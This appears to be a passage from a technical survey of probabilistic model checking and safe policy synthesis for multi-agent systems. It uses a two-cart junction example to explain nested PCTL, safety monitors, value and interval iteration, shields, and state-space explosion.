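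PAMC was designed to make satisfiability decidable. A formula is satisfiable if at least one system satisfies it, so deciding satisfiability lets a designer test whether a list of requirements is contradictory before building a model. Zhang and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for satisfiability and describe the problem as open for PCTL and PATL. Checking a PAMC formula on a given model takes time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in how deeply the formula alternates its two kinds of fixed point. Zhang and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state and remembers the history.

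### One policy for a whole nested formula

In the PCTL semantics of Forejt and colleagues, every P in a nested formula ranges over the policies separately. For example, WW satisfies

$$\neg\mathrm{P}_{<0.9}[\mathrm{X}\,\text{cross}_1]\;\wedge\;\neg\mathrm{P}_{<1}[\mathrm{X}\,\neg\text{cross}_1].$$

One policy sends cart 1 into the junction with probability 0.9, and another keeps it out with certainty. No single policy does both.

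Because of this separation, the algorithm can check one P at a time, starting with the innermost. It computes the set of states that satisfy that P, then treats the set as a new label when checking the next P. The total time is polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the size of the formula.

A designer who wants a controller needs one policy whose induced chain satisfies the whole formula. The step-by-step method does not work here, because whether a state satisfies the inner formula depends on what the policy does afterwards. A history-dependent policy can behave differently on each visit to a state, so no fixed set of states can serve as the new label.

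In *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives*, Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a history-dependent policy exists. They call the problem "highly undecidable", which implies that no procedure can even reliably confirm all the cases where the answer is yes. Their proof needs only the formulas "eventually" with probability exactly 5/8, exactly 1 or above 0, and "always" with probability 1. Checking whether every policy induces a chain that satisfies a nested PCTL formula is also undecidable, because the answer is no exactly when some policy induces a chain that satisfies the negated formula. Ordinary PCTL checking is thus tractable because it treats each P separately.

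Restricting the formulas or the policies makes the problem much easier. Most of the results below come from a survey in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026).

| Formulas | Policies | Does a suitable policy exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Several bounds of the form P≥q[G ¬p], without nesting | history-dependent | polynomial time |
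| PCTL | memoryless, deterministic | NP-complete |
| PCTL | memoryless, randomised | solvable with polynomial memory |
| PCTL in which satisfaction shows after finitely many steps | history-dependent | decidable, at triply exponential cost |
| PCTL in which violation shows after finitely many steps ("safe PCTL") | history-dependent | open |
| PCTL | history-dependent | undecidable |

The last row follows Brázdil and colleagues, who state their undecidability theorem for a fragment of PCTL itself. Ohlmann and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. Their introduction calls the problem undecidable, but their table lists it as unknown and assigns the undecidability to an extension of PCTL. The difficulty depends on the numerical bounds. If every bound only distinguishes probability 0 or 1 from the values in between, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, as Brázdil, Forejt and Kučera showed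 in *Controller Synthesis and Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (2008).

#### A fragment with a synthesis method

Ohlmann and colleagues make progress on the open case with a fragment of safe PCTL that they call Continuing PCTL:

$$\Phi ::= p\mid\neg p\mid\Phi\wedge\Phi\mid\mathrm{P}_{\ge q}[\psi],\qquad \psi ::= \Phi_1\,\mathrm{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2).$$

It allows nesting but has neither "or" nor X, and the condition before a weak until must still hold when the goal is reached. For the carts, the modeller therefore cannot write ¬cross₁ ∨ ¬cross₂, but can add a label "collision" that is true in CC and write G ¬collision. The strict priority formula, ¬cross₂ W (cross₁ ∧ ¬cross₂), has the required form, but ¬cross₂ W cross₁ does not.

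Their method turns the nested formula into a record of promises. For each state, the algorithm keeps a collection of vectors. A vector contains a lower bound on the probability of every ψ in the formula, and a 0 or 1 for every Φ, where 1 is a promise that Φ holds. The bound for $\Phi_1\,\mathrm{W}\,(\Phi_1\wedge\Phi_2)$ is

- 0 if the vector does not promise $\Phi_1$;
- 1 if it promises both $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$;
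- otherwise, the average of the bounds in the successor states, weighted by the probabilities of the actions and transitions.

A vector can guarantee P≥q[ψ] only if its bound for ψ is at least $q$. The algorithm starts with policies that can satisfy the plain label conditions forever with probability 1. It then works backwards, combining action probabilities with one vector for each successor, and keeps the best combinations. It stops when the initial state has a vector that meets every bound. The resulting policy uses the current vector as its memory, and Ohlmann and colleagues prove that this policy satisfies the formula.

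They also prove that the algorithm finds a policy after finitely many rounds if the formula is satisfiable with some slack, meaning that some policy would still satisfy it if every bound were slightly higher. This condition excludes any formula with a bound of 1, which cannot be raised. The starting policies already cover plain avoidance with certainty, but the theorem gives no guarantee for nested formulas with a bound of 1. The algorithm also has no test for failure, so it runs forever if no suitable policy exists and cannot establish that none does.

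A policy can satisfy a nested formula yet fail more often than a policy that violates it. Ohlmann and colleagues illustrate this with the formula P≥7/12[G P≥7/12[G ¬a]], where $a$ marks failure. One action leads to permanent safety with probability 1/2 and otherwise to a state with a 1/2 chance of failure, so it avoids failure with probability 3/4. But that state violates the inner bound of 7/12, so the run stays in states that meet the bound with probability only 1/2, and the policy violates the formula. Another action leads to permanent safety with probability 2/3 and to certain failure with probability 1/3. It satisfies the formula, although it avoids failure with probability only 2/3. Anyone who also cares about the overall failure rate has to bound it separately.

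The same effect appears in their experiments, where a robot has to reach a goal on slippery ground without touching the edges. In a 7 by 7 grid with a central wall, the best policy for the nested formula takes the right-hand corridor. It touches unsafe edges more often on average than a policy that takes the left-hand one, but it is less likely to enter high-risk states. Both this test and the other, on a 9 by 10 grid, involve a single robot, so they show that the method works but give little indication of how it would perform on the joint states of a fleet.

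### Carts that wait for ever

Carts that wait forever satisfy all three requirements in the table of cart formulas, including the collision formula, so a policy synthesised from these formulas alone may do nothing. Cart 1 can also secure safety with probability 1 against a hostile cart 2 by staying where it is.

One repair is to add a liveness requirement, here F (done₁ ∧ done₂). Since a run in which a cart never manages to start is always possible, the demand has to be probability 1, not every run:

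$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 1}\big[\mathrm{G}\,\neg(\text{cross}_1\wedge\text{cross}_2)\;\wedge\;\mathrm{F}\,(\text{done}_1\wedge\text{done}_2)\big].$$

The policy that sends cart 2 only after cart 1 is done satisfies this formula. It also finishes within ten steps with probability 0.9998, so the designer could require a deadline instead. If the formula has to hold under all policies, it fails, because one of them is to wait for ever. The modeller then has to exclude such policies with a fairness assumption, for example that a cart that remains able to go will eventually try.

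The other repair is to maximise a reward, but only over the safe policies. Adalat and colleagues formulate the problem this way:

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the team's total reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma<1$ gives later rewards less weight. Suppose that each step before both carts are done costs 1, and $\gamma=0.99$. Waiting for ever then costs 100 in total, while sending the carts one after the other costs less than 5.

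The reward still has to favour finishing. If it counts only the fuel the carts use, waiting remains optimal. The repair also fails if the safe set contains only waiting, which can happen when the quantifier is too strict. For example, if each cart may go only when going is safe whatever the other cart does, neither may ever go from WW, because the other might go at the same time. Adalat and colleagues avoid this deadlock by giving each agent a local obligation that the others can rely on, such as "cart 2 stays out until cart 1 is done".

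## Computing the best and worst case over all policies

Checking a safety formula comes down to calculating the probability of reaching a bad state. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compile the formula into a monitor.
2. Combine the monitor with the decision process to form a product model.
3. Compute the lowest and highest probability, over all policies, of reaching a product state in which the monitor is bad.
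4. Compare these probabilities with the required bound, and read off a policy that attains them.

### From the formula to a monitor

A monitor reads the labels of a run one step at a time and enters its bad state as soon as they form a bad prefix. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that every safety formula of LTL has a monitor with finitely many states. One way to build it is to split the formula into a condition on the current labels and an obligation for the rest of the run:

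$$\mathrm{G}\,\varphi\equiv\varphi\wedge\mathrm{X}\,\mathrm{G}\,\varphi,\qquad \varphi\,\mathrm{W}\,\psi\equiv\psi\vee\big(\varphi\wedge\mathrm{X}(\varphi\,\mathrm{W}\,\psi)\big).$$

The obligation left over after a step is again a formula, and each distinct obligation becomes one state of the monitor.

The collision and priority requirements together are G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂) ∧ (¬cross₂ W cross₁). If neither cart is in the junction, the whole formula must still be satisfied. If only cart 1 is there, the priority requirement is permanently satisfied and only the collision formula remains. If cart 2 is there first, or both enter together, no continuation can satisfy the formula. This gives two live states, "before" and "after" cart 1's first entry, and one bad state.

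| Monitor state | Neither in junction | Only cart 1 | Only cart 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before | before | after | bad | bad |
| after | after | after | after | bad |
| bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

The compiler has to detect when two obligations are equivalent, or it creates more states than necessary. Even with perfect simplification, a long formula can need a very large monitor.

### The product model

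With the original carts, the joint state shows whether cart 1 has entered the junction, because a cart in W has never left W. We make the monitor's memory necessary by letting a cart in D return to W at the next step with probability 1, so that it can cross again. WW can now be the start of the run or a pause between crossings, and the joint state alone does not distinguish the two.

A state of the product model is a pair $(s,q)$ of a joint state and a monitor state. Let $L(s')$ be the labels that are true in $s'$, and let $\tau$ be the monitor's transition function. The transition probabilities are

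$$\delta_\otimes\big((s,q),a\big)\big((s',q')\big)=\begin{cases}\delta(s,a)(s')&\text{if }q'=\tau(q,L(s')),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The joint state moves as before, and the monitor then reads the labels of the new joint state. The monitor also reads the labels of the initial state, so the returning carts start in (WW, before).

Nine joint states and three monitor states make 27 pairs, of which 17 can occur. "Before" can occur only with WW, since any entry into the junction changes the monitor state. "After" can occur with every joint state except CC, which is a collision, and DD, which two returning carts can reach only from CC. The bad state can occur with all nine joint states.

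The action "cart 1 waits, cart 2 goes" leads to a bad state with probability 0.9 in (WW, before) but is harmless in (WW, after).

Because the monitor is deterministic, each run of the original model corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. Goodall and colleagues conclude that, for every policy $\sigma$ and its counterpart $\sigma_\otimes$ on the product,

$$\Pr^{\sigma}(\varphi)=1-\Pr^{\sigma_\otimes}(\mathrm{F}\,\text{bad}).$$

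The lowest probability of safety is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching a bad state, and the highest probability of safety is 1 minus the lowest probability of reaching one. This would not hold if the monitor could choose between several next states, because the calculation would treat the monitor's choice as another decision made by the policy.

For the returning carts, the lowest violation probability is 0 and the highest is 1, since cart 2 can keep trying to go while cart 1 waits.

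### The highest and lowest probability of a collision

For G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂), the monitor has one live state and turns bad exactly when the carts reach CC. For the original carts, which stay in D, the nine joint states are enough if CC is made final.

Let $B$ be the set of bad states and $Z$ the set of states from which no path leads to $B$. The highest probabilities $x_s$ of reaching $B$ satisfy the Bellman equations

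$$x_s=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }s\in B,\\0&\text{if }s\in Z,\\\displaystyle\max_{a}\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the lowest probabilities, "min" replaces "max", and $Z$ becomes the set of states from which some policy avoids $B$ with certainty.

A backward search from CC finds only WW, CW and WC, so $Z$ contains the five states in which at least one cart is done. In CW, cart 2 can wait or go:

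$$x_{CW}=\max\{\,0.2\,x_{CW},\;\;0.18+0.02\,x_{CW}\,\}.$$

The solution is $0.18/0.98\approx0.1837$, which cart 2 achieves by going. By symmetry, $x_{WC}$ has the same value. The equation for WW has one term for each of the four joint actions:

$$x_{WW}=\max\{\,x_{WW},\;0.9\,x_{CW}+0.1\,x_{WW},\;0.9\,x_{WC}+0.1\,x_{WW},\;0.81+0.09\,x_{CW}+0.09\,x_{WC}+0.01\,x_{WW}\,\}.$$

If both carts go, the last term gives $x_{WW}=(0.81+0.18\cdot0.1837)/0.99\approx0.8516$. The worst policy is therefore "both always go".

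However, every value from 0.8516 to 1 solves this equation, because the first term, for waiting, is $x_{WW}$ itself. As Forejt and colleagues explain, the highest reachability probabilities are the least solution of the equations. For the lowest probabilities, the solution is unique once the states with value 0 are fixed.

#### Three ways to solve the equations

Linear programming finds the least solution directly:

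$$\text{minimise }\sum_s x_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_s\ge\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a)(s')\,x_{s'}\ \text{ for all }s\notin B\cup Z\text{ and all available }a,$$

with $x_s=1$ on $B$ and $x_s=0$ on $Z$. The constraints keep $x_s$ at least as high as the value of every action, and the minimisation removes any excess. For the carts, the exact results are $x_{CW}=9/49$ and $x_{WW}=459/539$. For the lowest probabilities, the programme maximises the sum and the inequalities point the other way.

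Value iteration assigns 1 to states in $B$ and 0 to all others, then repeatedly computes new values by substituting the current ones into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations. After $n$ sweeps, the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching $B$ within $n$ steps.

| Sweep | WW | CW and WC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8100 | 0.1800 |
| 2 | 0.8505 | 0.1836 |
| 3 | 0.8516 | 0.1837 |

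A variant called Gauss-Seidel iteration uses each new value as soon as it is available. If it updates CW and WC before WW, the first sweep already gives 0.8424 for WW.

Policy iteration improves a policy instead of a list of values. Suppose it starts with carts that always wait, so WW, CW and WC all have value 0. Going in WW would raise its value to 0.81, and going in CW or WC would raise the value there to 0.18, so the policy changes in all three states. Under the new policy, the value is 0.8516 in WW and 0.1837 in CW and WC. No other action improves these values, so the algorithm stops.

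Linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. PRISM and Storm, the leading probabilistic model checkers, use variants of value iteration by default.

The number of sweeps depends on more than the size of the model. In measurements by Forejt and colleagues, a consensus protocol with 166,016 states required 70,681 sweeps, while a network protocol with 1,460,287 states required 118. Policy iteration examined only six policies for the consensus protocol, but it had to analyse each one iteratively and took 196 seconds, compared with 369 for value iteration and 190 for Gauss-Seidel.

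Value iteration also extends to models with uncertain probabilities. At every step, the method of Wang and colleagues uses the permitted distribution that makes success least likely, which gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

#### The verdict

The lowest collision probability is 0, since the carts can take turns.

The probability of no collision therefore ranges from $1-0.8516=0.1484$ to 1. When every policy must meet the bound, P≥0.1[G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂)] holds and P≥0.2[G ¬(cross₁ ∧ cross₂)] fails.

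A monitor of this kind cannot check the liveness requirement that both carts eventually finish. Forejt and colleagues instead use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects an infinite run according to which automaton states recur forever. The algorithm then looks for end components of the product, which are sets of states and actions within which a policy can stay forever and travel from any state to any other. If the automaton accepts runs that stay in a component and keep visiting all its states, a policy that reaches the component can satisfy the formula with probability 1 from there. For "no collision, and both carts finish", the accepting component is DD without an earlier collision, and carts that take turns reach it with probability 1.

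### Reading off a policy

Choosing an action that attains the minimum in each state gives a policy with the lowest probability, but choosing one that attains the maximum can fail to give the highest. In WW, waiting attains the maximum of 0.8516 because it leads straight back to WW, but carts that always wait never collide. Forejt and colleagues avoid this problem by recording an action during value iteration only when it strictly increases the state's value. For WW, they record "both go" in the first sweep, and waiting never replaces it.

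The resulting policy is memoryless and deterministic on the product, and no other policy can do better for a single safety property. The chance of reaching a bad state depends only on the current product state and on what the policy does next, so a policy that behaves differently on two visits to the same state can use the better behaviour both times. Randomising does not help either, because it gives a weighted average of the action values, which cannot exceed the largest one.

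On the original model, this policy may need to remember the monitor state. In the example of the returning carts, a memoryless policy on joint states has to treat every visit to WW the same way, so it can guarantee the priority rule only by never sending cart 2 from WW. Cart 2 can then start safely only in the single step when cart 1 is in D. A policy on the product can hold cart 2 back in (WW, before) and send it in (WW, after).

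A policy may need to randomise to satisfy several probability bounds at once. Suppose the original carts must never collide, and each must be the first to enter the junction with probability at least 0.5. A deterministic policy, even one with memory, has to send one cart alone at the first attempt. That cart enters with probability 0.9, so the other is first with probability at most 0.1. A policy that chooses the cart by a fair coin toss before each attempt satisfies both bounds.

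Forejt and colleagues find such policies with a different linear programme. Its unknowns $y_{s,a}$ are the expected numbers of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. For the carts, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ count the attempts from WW by cart 1 alone and cart 2 alone. The run starts in WW once and returns there after every failed attempt, so

$$1+0.1\,(y_1+y_2)=y_1+y_2,\qquad 0.9\,y_1\ge0.5,\qquad 0.9\,y_2\ge0.5.$$

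The only solution is $y_1=y_2=5/9$, so the policy chooses each cart with probability $y_1/(y_1+y_2)=1/2$. The paper's own example requires one event to have probability at least 0.6 and a second, mutually exclusive event to have probability at least 0.3. It uses a solution whose policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 3/7 and 4/7.

### Finding all safe choices without probabilities

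When every possible run has to be safe, the exact probabilities do not matter, so a search of the product graph can replace the numerical calculation:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Delete every state-action pair that can lead outside the remaining set.
3. Delete every state that has no action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For the original carts and the collision formula, 15 pairs start outside CC. The first pass deletes the three that can lead to CC. Every state still has an action, so the second pass changes nothing. The remaining 12 pairs include all the ways of taking turns.

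Repeating the deletion matters when an action can lead to a collision more than one step later. Suppose a cart that sets off enters an approach state A, where it can no longer brake, and reaches the junction one step later. "Both go" in WW now leads to AA instead of CC, so the first pass does not delete it. But the only action in AA leads to CC, so the first pass deletes AA, along with CA and AC, where the carts may also collide at the next step. The second pass then deletes "both go" in WW, because it can lead to AA. It also deletes the actions in which a waiting cart sets off while the other is in A or C.

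For the returning carts with both requirements, the search deletes five of the 18 pairs in live states that can occur. It deletes "Only cart 2 goes" in (WW, before) but keeps it in (WW, after).

A policy that uses only the remaining pairs can never reach a bad state, while one that uses a deleted pair in a state it can reach has a positive probability of violating the formula, whatever it does afterwards. Goodall and colleagues use the remaining pairs as a shield, letting a learning algorithm choose freely among them to maximise its reward. This shield filters joint actions, and dividing it between agents that choose separately is harder.

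A list of permitted pairs is no longer enough when the bound allows some risk. Suppose the returning carts may collide with probability at most 0.2. If cart 2 follows cart 1 into the junction once, the risk is 0.184, which is acceptable if the carts take no other risks. If it does so on two separate crossings, the total risk rises to $1-0.8163^2\approx0.33$. Whether the action is permissible therefore depends on the risks the policy takes before and after it.

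### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration usually stops when no value has changed by more than a small threshold $\varepsilon$ in the last sweep. The error can still be large at that point, because many more small changes may follow. The values approach the highest violation probability from below, so stopping early makes the system look safer than it is.

Forejt and colleagues give an example of a machine that can attempt a task in two ways. The cautious way succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise allows another attempt. The risky way succeeds or fails permanently with probability 0.5 each. Repeating the cautious way gives the highest success probability, $0.3/0.4=0.75$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, value iteration stops after 23 sweeps and returns 0.74849, an error of 0.00151. If success were the forbidden event and its maximum permitted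 probability were 0.749, the system would wrongly pass the check.

The error can be far larger than the stopping threshold $\varepsilon$. For example, if a fleet has a collision with probability $5\cdot10^{-7}$ at each step, retires unharmed with the same probability, and otherwise continues, it eventually has a collision with probability 1/2. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, value iteration stops after the first sweep and returns $5\cdot10^{-7}$, which is too low by a factor of a million.

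*Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, by Baier, Klein and colleagues, cites findings that implementations of value iteration can give results that are wrong by several orders of magnitude. However, *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the error had stayed within the chosen $\varepsilon$ in most case studies up to then. This is reassuring for typical models, but a verification tool must also be correct on unusual ones.

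#### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration combines ordinary value iteration, which approaches the true value from below, with a second sequence that approaches it from above. Haddad and Monmege developed it in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* to obtain a stopping rule with a guaranteed error bound. The upper sequence uses the same equations but starts with 1 everywhere except on $Z$. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the algorithm can stop as soon as the gap is small enough.

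This needs some preparation. In the cart example, the upper value of WW starts at 1, and the action "both wait" leads back to WW with certainty, so the maximum on the right-hand side stays at 1 in every iteration. This happens because WW and "both wait" form an end component. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) states that the upper sequence can converge to a wrong value only if end components are present.

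The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions that lead out. This is correct because a policy can move from any state in the component to the one with the best exit, so all of them have the same highest reachability probability (*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, 2023). For WW, collapsing removes "both wait".

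| Sweep | Lower value of WW | Upper value, "both wait" kept | Upper value, "both wait" removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81000 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.85050 | 1 | 0.85600 |
| 3 | 0.85155 | 1 | 0.85168 |
| 4 | 0.85158 | 1 | 0.85158 |

After four sweeps the gap is below 0.000003.

For the imaginary fleet, the gap is still almost 1 after one sweep, so interval iteration continues. Each sweep shrinks the gap by only one part in a million, so reducing it to $10^{-6}$ takes about 13.8 million sweeps.

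*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) introduced a method that is often faster. After $k$ sweeps, it considers both the probability that the run has reached the target and the probability that its outcome is still undecided. The fleet has only one undecided state, with value $v$, so one sweep gives

$$v=5\cdot10^{-7}+(1-10^{-6})\,v,$$

and hence $v=1/2$. In a Markov chain with several undecided states, the smallest and largest solutions of such equations give a lower and an upper bound.

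Optimistic value iteration instead runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping rule applies, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result. It runs another sweep from this guess, and if no state's value rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the fleet, a first guess of $1.5\cdot10^{-6}$ fails because the next sweep raises it to almost $2\cdot10^{-6}$, so the method must continue with a smaller threshold. In difficult cases, it may need many such attempts and take longer than the other two methods.

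Rounding can still invalidate a mathematically correct bound, because computers store most probabilities only approximately. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) presents an implementation whose correctness proof covers the floating-point arithmetic.

If opposing agents choose their actions simultaneously, collapsing end components in this way no longer works, because good strategies may have to be randomised. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) gives the first sound stopping rule for value iteration on such games. For states where play can get stuck, the rule repeatedly lowers the upper bounds to the best value that the players can obtain by leaving.

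## Estimating the cost: why the state space explodes

The algorithm that checks two carts also works for twenty, but then no ordinary computer can finish the calculation. The numbers of joint states, joint actions and transitions grow exponentially with the number of agents, which is known as state-space explosion. We can calculate these numbers before building the model.

### How agents multiply

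Suppose that the agents move independently, as the carts do. Let agent $i$ have $S_i$ states, $C_i$ pairs of a state and an available action, and $T_i$ transitions with positive probability. The joint model then has

$$\prod_i S_i\ \text{states},\qquad \prod_i C_i\ \text{state-action pairs},\qquad \prod_i T_i\ \text{transitions}.$$

For $n$ carts, this gives $3^n$ states, $4^n$ pairs and $6^n$ transitions.

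Value iteration needs one number per state, which takes 8 bytes at the usual precision. A solver normally stores the transitions as well. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a file format for storing them that PRISM and Storm both support. The format lists the probability and target state of every transition and uses two indexes to locate each state's actions and each action's transitions. If every entry takes 8 bytes, the model needs 16 bytes per transition, 8 per state-action pair and 8 per state.

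| Carts | States | State-action pairs | Transitions | One value per state | Stored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 16 | 36 | 72 bytes | 776 bytes |
| 5 | 243 | 1,024 | 7,776 | 1.9 KB | 135 KB |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 | 60,466,176 | 472 KB | 0.98 GB |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 28 GB | 58 million GB |

A model with ten carts fits in a laptop's memory. A machine with 128 GB of memory can hold the model with twelve carts, which needs 35 GB, but not the one with thirteen, which needs 209 GB.

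A program could save memory by recomputing the joint transitions as needed from the six transitions of a single cart. Twenty carts would then need little more than the 28 GB for the values. But a straightforward sweep of value iteration must still process all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ transitions, which takes 42 days at a billion transitions per second. The state in which all twenty carts are waiting has 3.5 billion outgoing transitions.

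Most agents have more than three states. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid has 100 states, and it has five actions if it can stay put or move in four directions. Suppose each action has two possible outcomes, for example because the robot sometimes slips.

| Robots | States | State-action pairs | Transitions | One value per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 10⁶ | 80 KB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 8 MB |
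| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 80 GB |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 9.8 × 10²⁶ | 10³⁰ | 8 × 10¹¹ GB |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁵³ | 10⁶⁰ | 8 × 10³¹ GB |

The stored model takes 17 GB for three robots and over 16,000 GB for four. Extra detail about each robot also enlarges the model. Adding a battery with ten levels gives each robot 1,000 states instead of 100, so three robots have a billion joint states instead of a million.

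#### When the product is only an upper bound

The number of joint states is also multiplied by the number of states the surroundings can be in. A building with ten rooms, each burning, damaged or intact, has 59,049 states, as many as ten carts have. If the agents influence each other's movements, the number of joint states stays the same, but the number of transitions is no longer the product of the agents' individual transition counts. In the most general model, every joint action could lead to every joint state.

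Some joint states may be unreachable, such as those with two carts crossing when a signal controls the junction. The algorithm can also merge all bad states into one. For twenty carts and the requirement that no two are ever in the junction together, this leaves

$$2^{20}+20\cdot2^{19}\approx 11.5\text{ million}$$

states that are not bad. In these states, at most one cart is crossing and every other cart is waiting or done. That is 300 times fewer than before, but these states still have about 27 billion joint actions between them, because each waiting cart can either go or wait. An index with 8 bytes per joint action would take 214 GB. Counting only the states would make this model look small enough for a laptop.

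### How the formula multiplies the states again

Because the monitor is deterministic, adding it multiplies the numbers of states, state-action pairs and transitions by at most $m$, the number of monitor states. The priority and collision requirements need only three monitor states, but some short formulas need very large monitors.

Consider the requirement that whenever cart 1 is in the junction, cart 2 is out of it exactly $k$ steps later:

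$$\mathrm{G}\,(\neg\text{cross}_1\vee\mathrm{X}^k\,\neg\text{cross}_2),$$

where $\mathrm{X}^k$ stands for $k$ consecutive X operators. The monitor has to remember at which of the last $k$ steps cart 1 was in the junction. There are $2^k$ possibilities, and no two of them can share a monitor state, because some continuation violates the formula after one and not after the other. For $k=20$, the monitor has 1,048,576 live states.

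The product model may need far fewer monitor states. The original cart crosses only once, so the steps it spends in the junction form one unbroken block. A 20-step window can contain such a block in 210 ways, or none of it, so at most 211 live monitor states can occur. A program that builds the product outwards from the initial state never creates the others.

The growth can also be doubly exponential. Suppose that parcels on a conveyor show codes of $k$ bits, and the code shown at the final gate must differ from every earlier one. A formula can compare two codes bit by bit, so its length grows roughly as $k^2$. The monitor must record the set of codes already seen. There are $2^k$ codes, so there are $2^{2^k}$ possible sets. Four bits give 65,536 sets, and five bits give about 4.3 billion.

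The size of a monitor grows at most doubly exponentially with the number of subformulas in the original formula. Each obligation left over after a step combines these subformulas with "and" and "or", and $j$ subformulas have at most $2^{2^j}$ logically different combinations. Kupferman and Vardi showed that doubly exponential growth is the general worst case for automata that recognise all bad prefixes of a safety formula.

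Checking only whether some run can violate the formula takes less computation. The algorithm has to find just one violating run and doesn't calculate probabilities, so it can use a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Such an automaton needs at most exponentially many states in the length of the formula.

### Why the same problem is both polynomial and exponential

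Street and colleagues describe exact solution methods as intractable for joint models of robot teams, while *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, by Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Both claims can be true because they are based on different measures of input size.

We can describe twenty carts in 80 lines by writing the four-line table for one cart twenty times, or we can list all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ joint transitions. An algorithm that takes $N^2$ steps on a list of $N$ transitions is polynomial in $N$. But for $n$ carts $N=6^n$, so the algorithm takes $36^n$ steps, which is exponential in the number of carts and hence in the length of the shorter description.

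| Input | Question | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of all states and transitions, with a fixed monitor | What is the highest or lowest probability of reaching a bad state? | polynomial in the list |
| List of all states and transitions, with an LTL formula | What is the highest or lowest probability that the formula holds? | polynomial in the list, doubly exponential in the formula |
| Variables, with rules for how actions change them | Can some policy reach a given state with at least a given probability? | exponential in the description |

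Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also proved that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so that running time is unavoidable for LTL formulas in general. Most safety requirements are short and have small monitors, so in practice the number of agents is usually a bigger obstacle than the formula.

In 1997, Littman proved that for planning models described by variables, deciding whether a plan can reach a goal with sufficient probability is complete for exponential time. If the "goal" is a collision, this is the problem of determining how bad the worst policy can be. Exponential time is enough because $k$ true-or-false variables have at most $2^k$ combinations of values, so an algorithm can list them all and solve the resulting model. Complexity theorists have proved that problems complete for exponential time require more than polynomial time, which nobody has proved for NP-complete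 problems. In 1998, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied the search for small plans, which is easier in theory because polynomial memory is enough.

The input format also affects the complexity of checking models without probabilities. Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, report that checking systems described agent by agent ranges from PSPACE-complete to undecidable, and that faithful models of real systems can be too large even to generate.

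These are worst-case results, and a short description often has regularities that a program can exploit. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues listed every transition of a randomly generated transition system in PRISM's modelling language. PRISM read the list in seconds for 10,000 states but could not read it within an hour for 100,000. PRISM can read a model with tens of millions of states in seconds when the model has a compact description.

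#### The polynomial algorithm is often slower

Value iteration and policy iteration, unlike linear programming, can take exponential time in the worst case, but value iteration usually does better in practice. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues) compares these methods on 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each.

| Method in Storm | Correct | Incorrect | No result |
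|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi, the most successful solver | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Exact linear programming with Z3 | 1 | 0 | 79 |

Optimistic value iteration and interval iteration each solved 77 problems in Storm with no relative error above 0.001, so their reliable stopping rules added little overhead on these benchmarks.

Hartmanns and colleagues included only problems that at least one algorithm had solved within two minutes in a preliminary run, which favours successful methods. The results are useful for choosing an algorithm for a model of manageable size, but not for estimating how large a model can be.

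### What tools have handled

Most tools expand a short description into an explicit model before solving it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game that has about 22,500 states. For models with millions of states, expanding the description can take longer than solving the model.

*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* gives a clear example. Hyperproperties compare several runs or starting points, for example by requiring that two initial states lead to the same result with equal probability. They are more complicated than plain safety, but the tool still has to build the state space first. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) reports these times for a protocol in which processes hold tokens:

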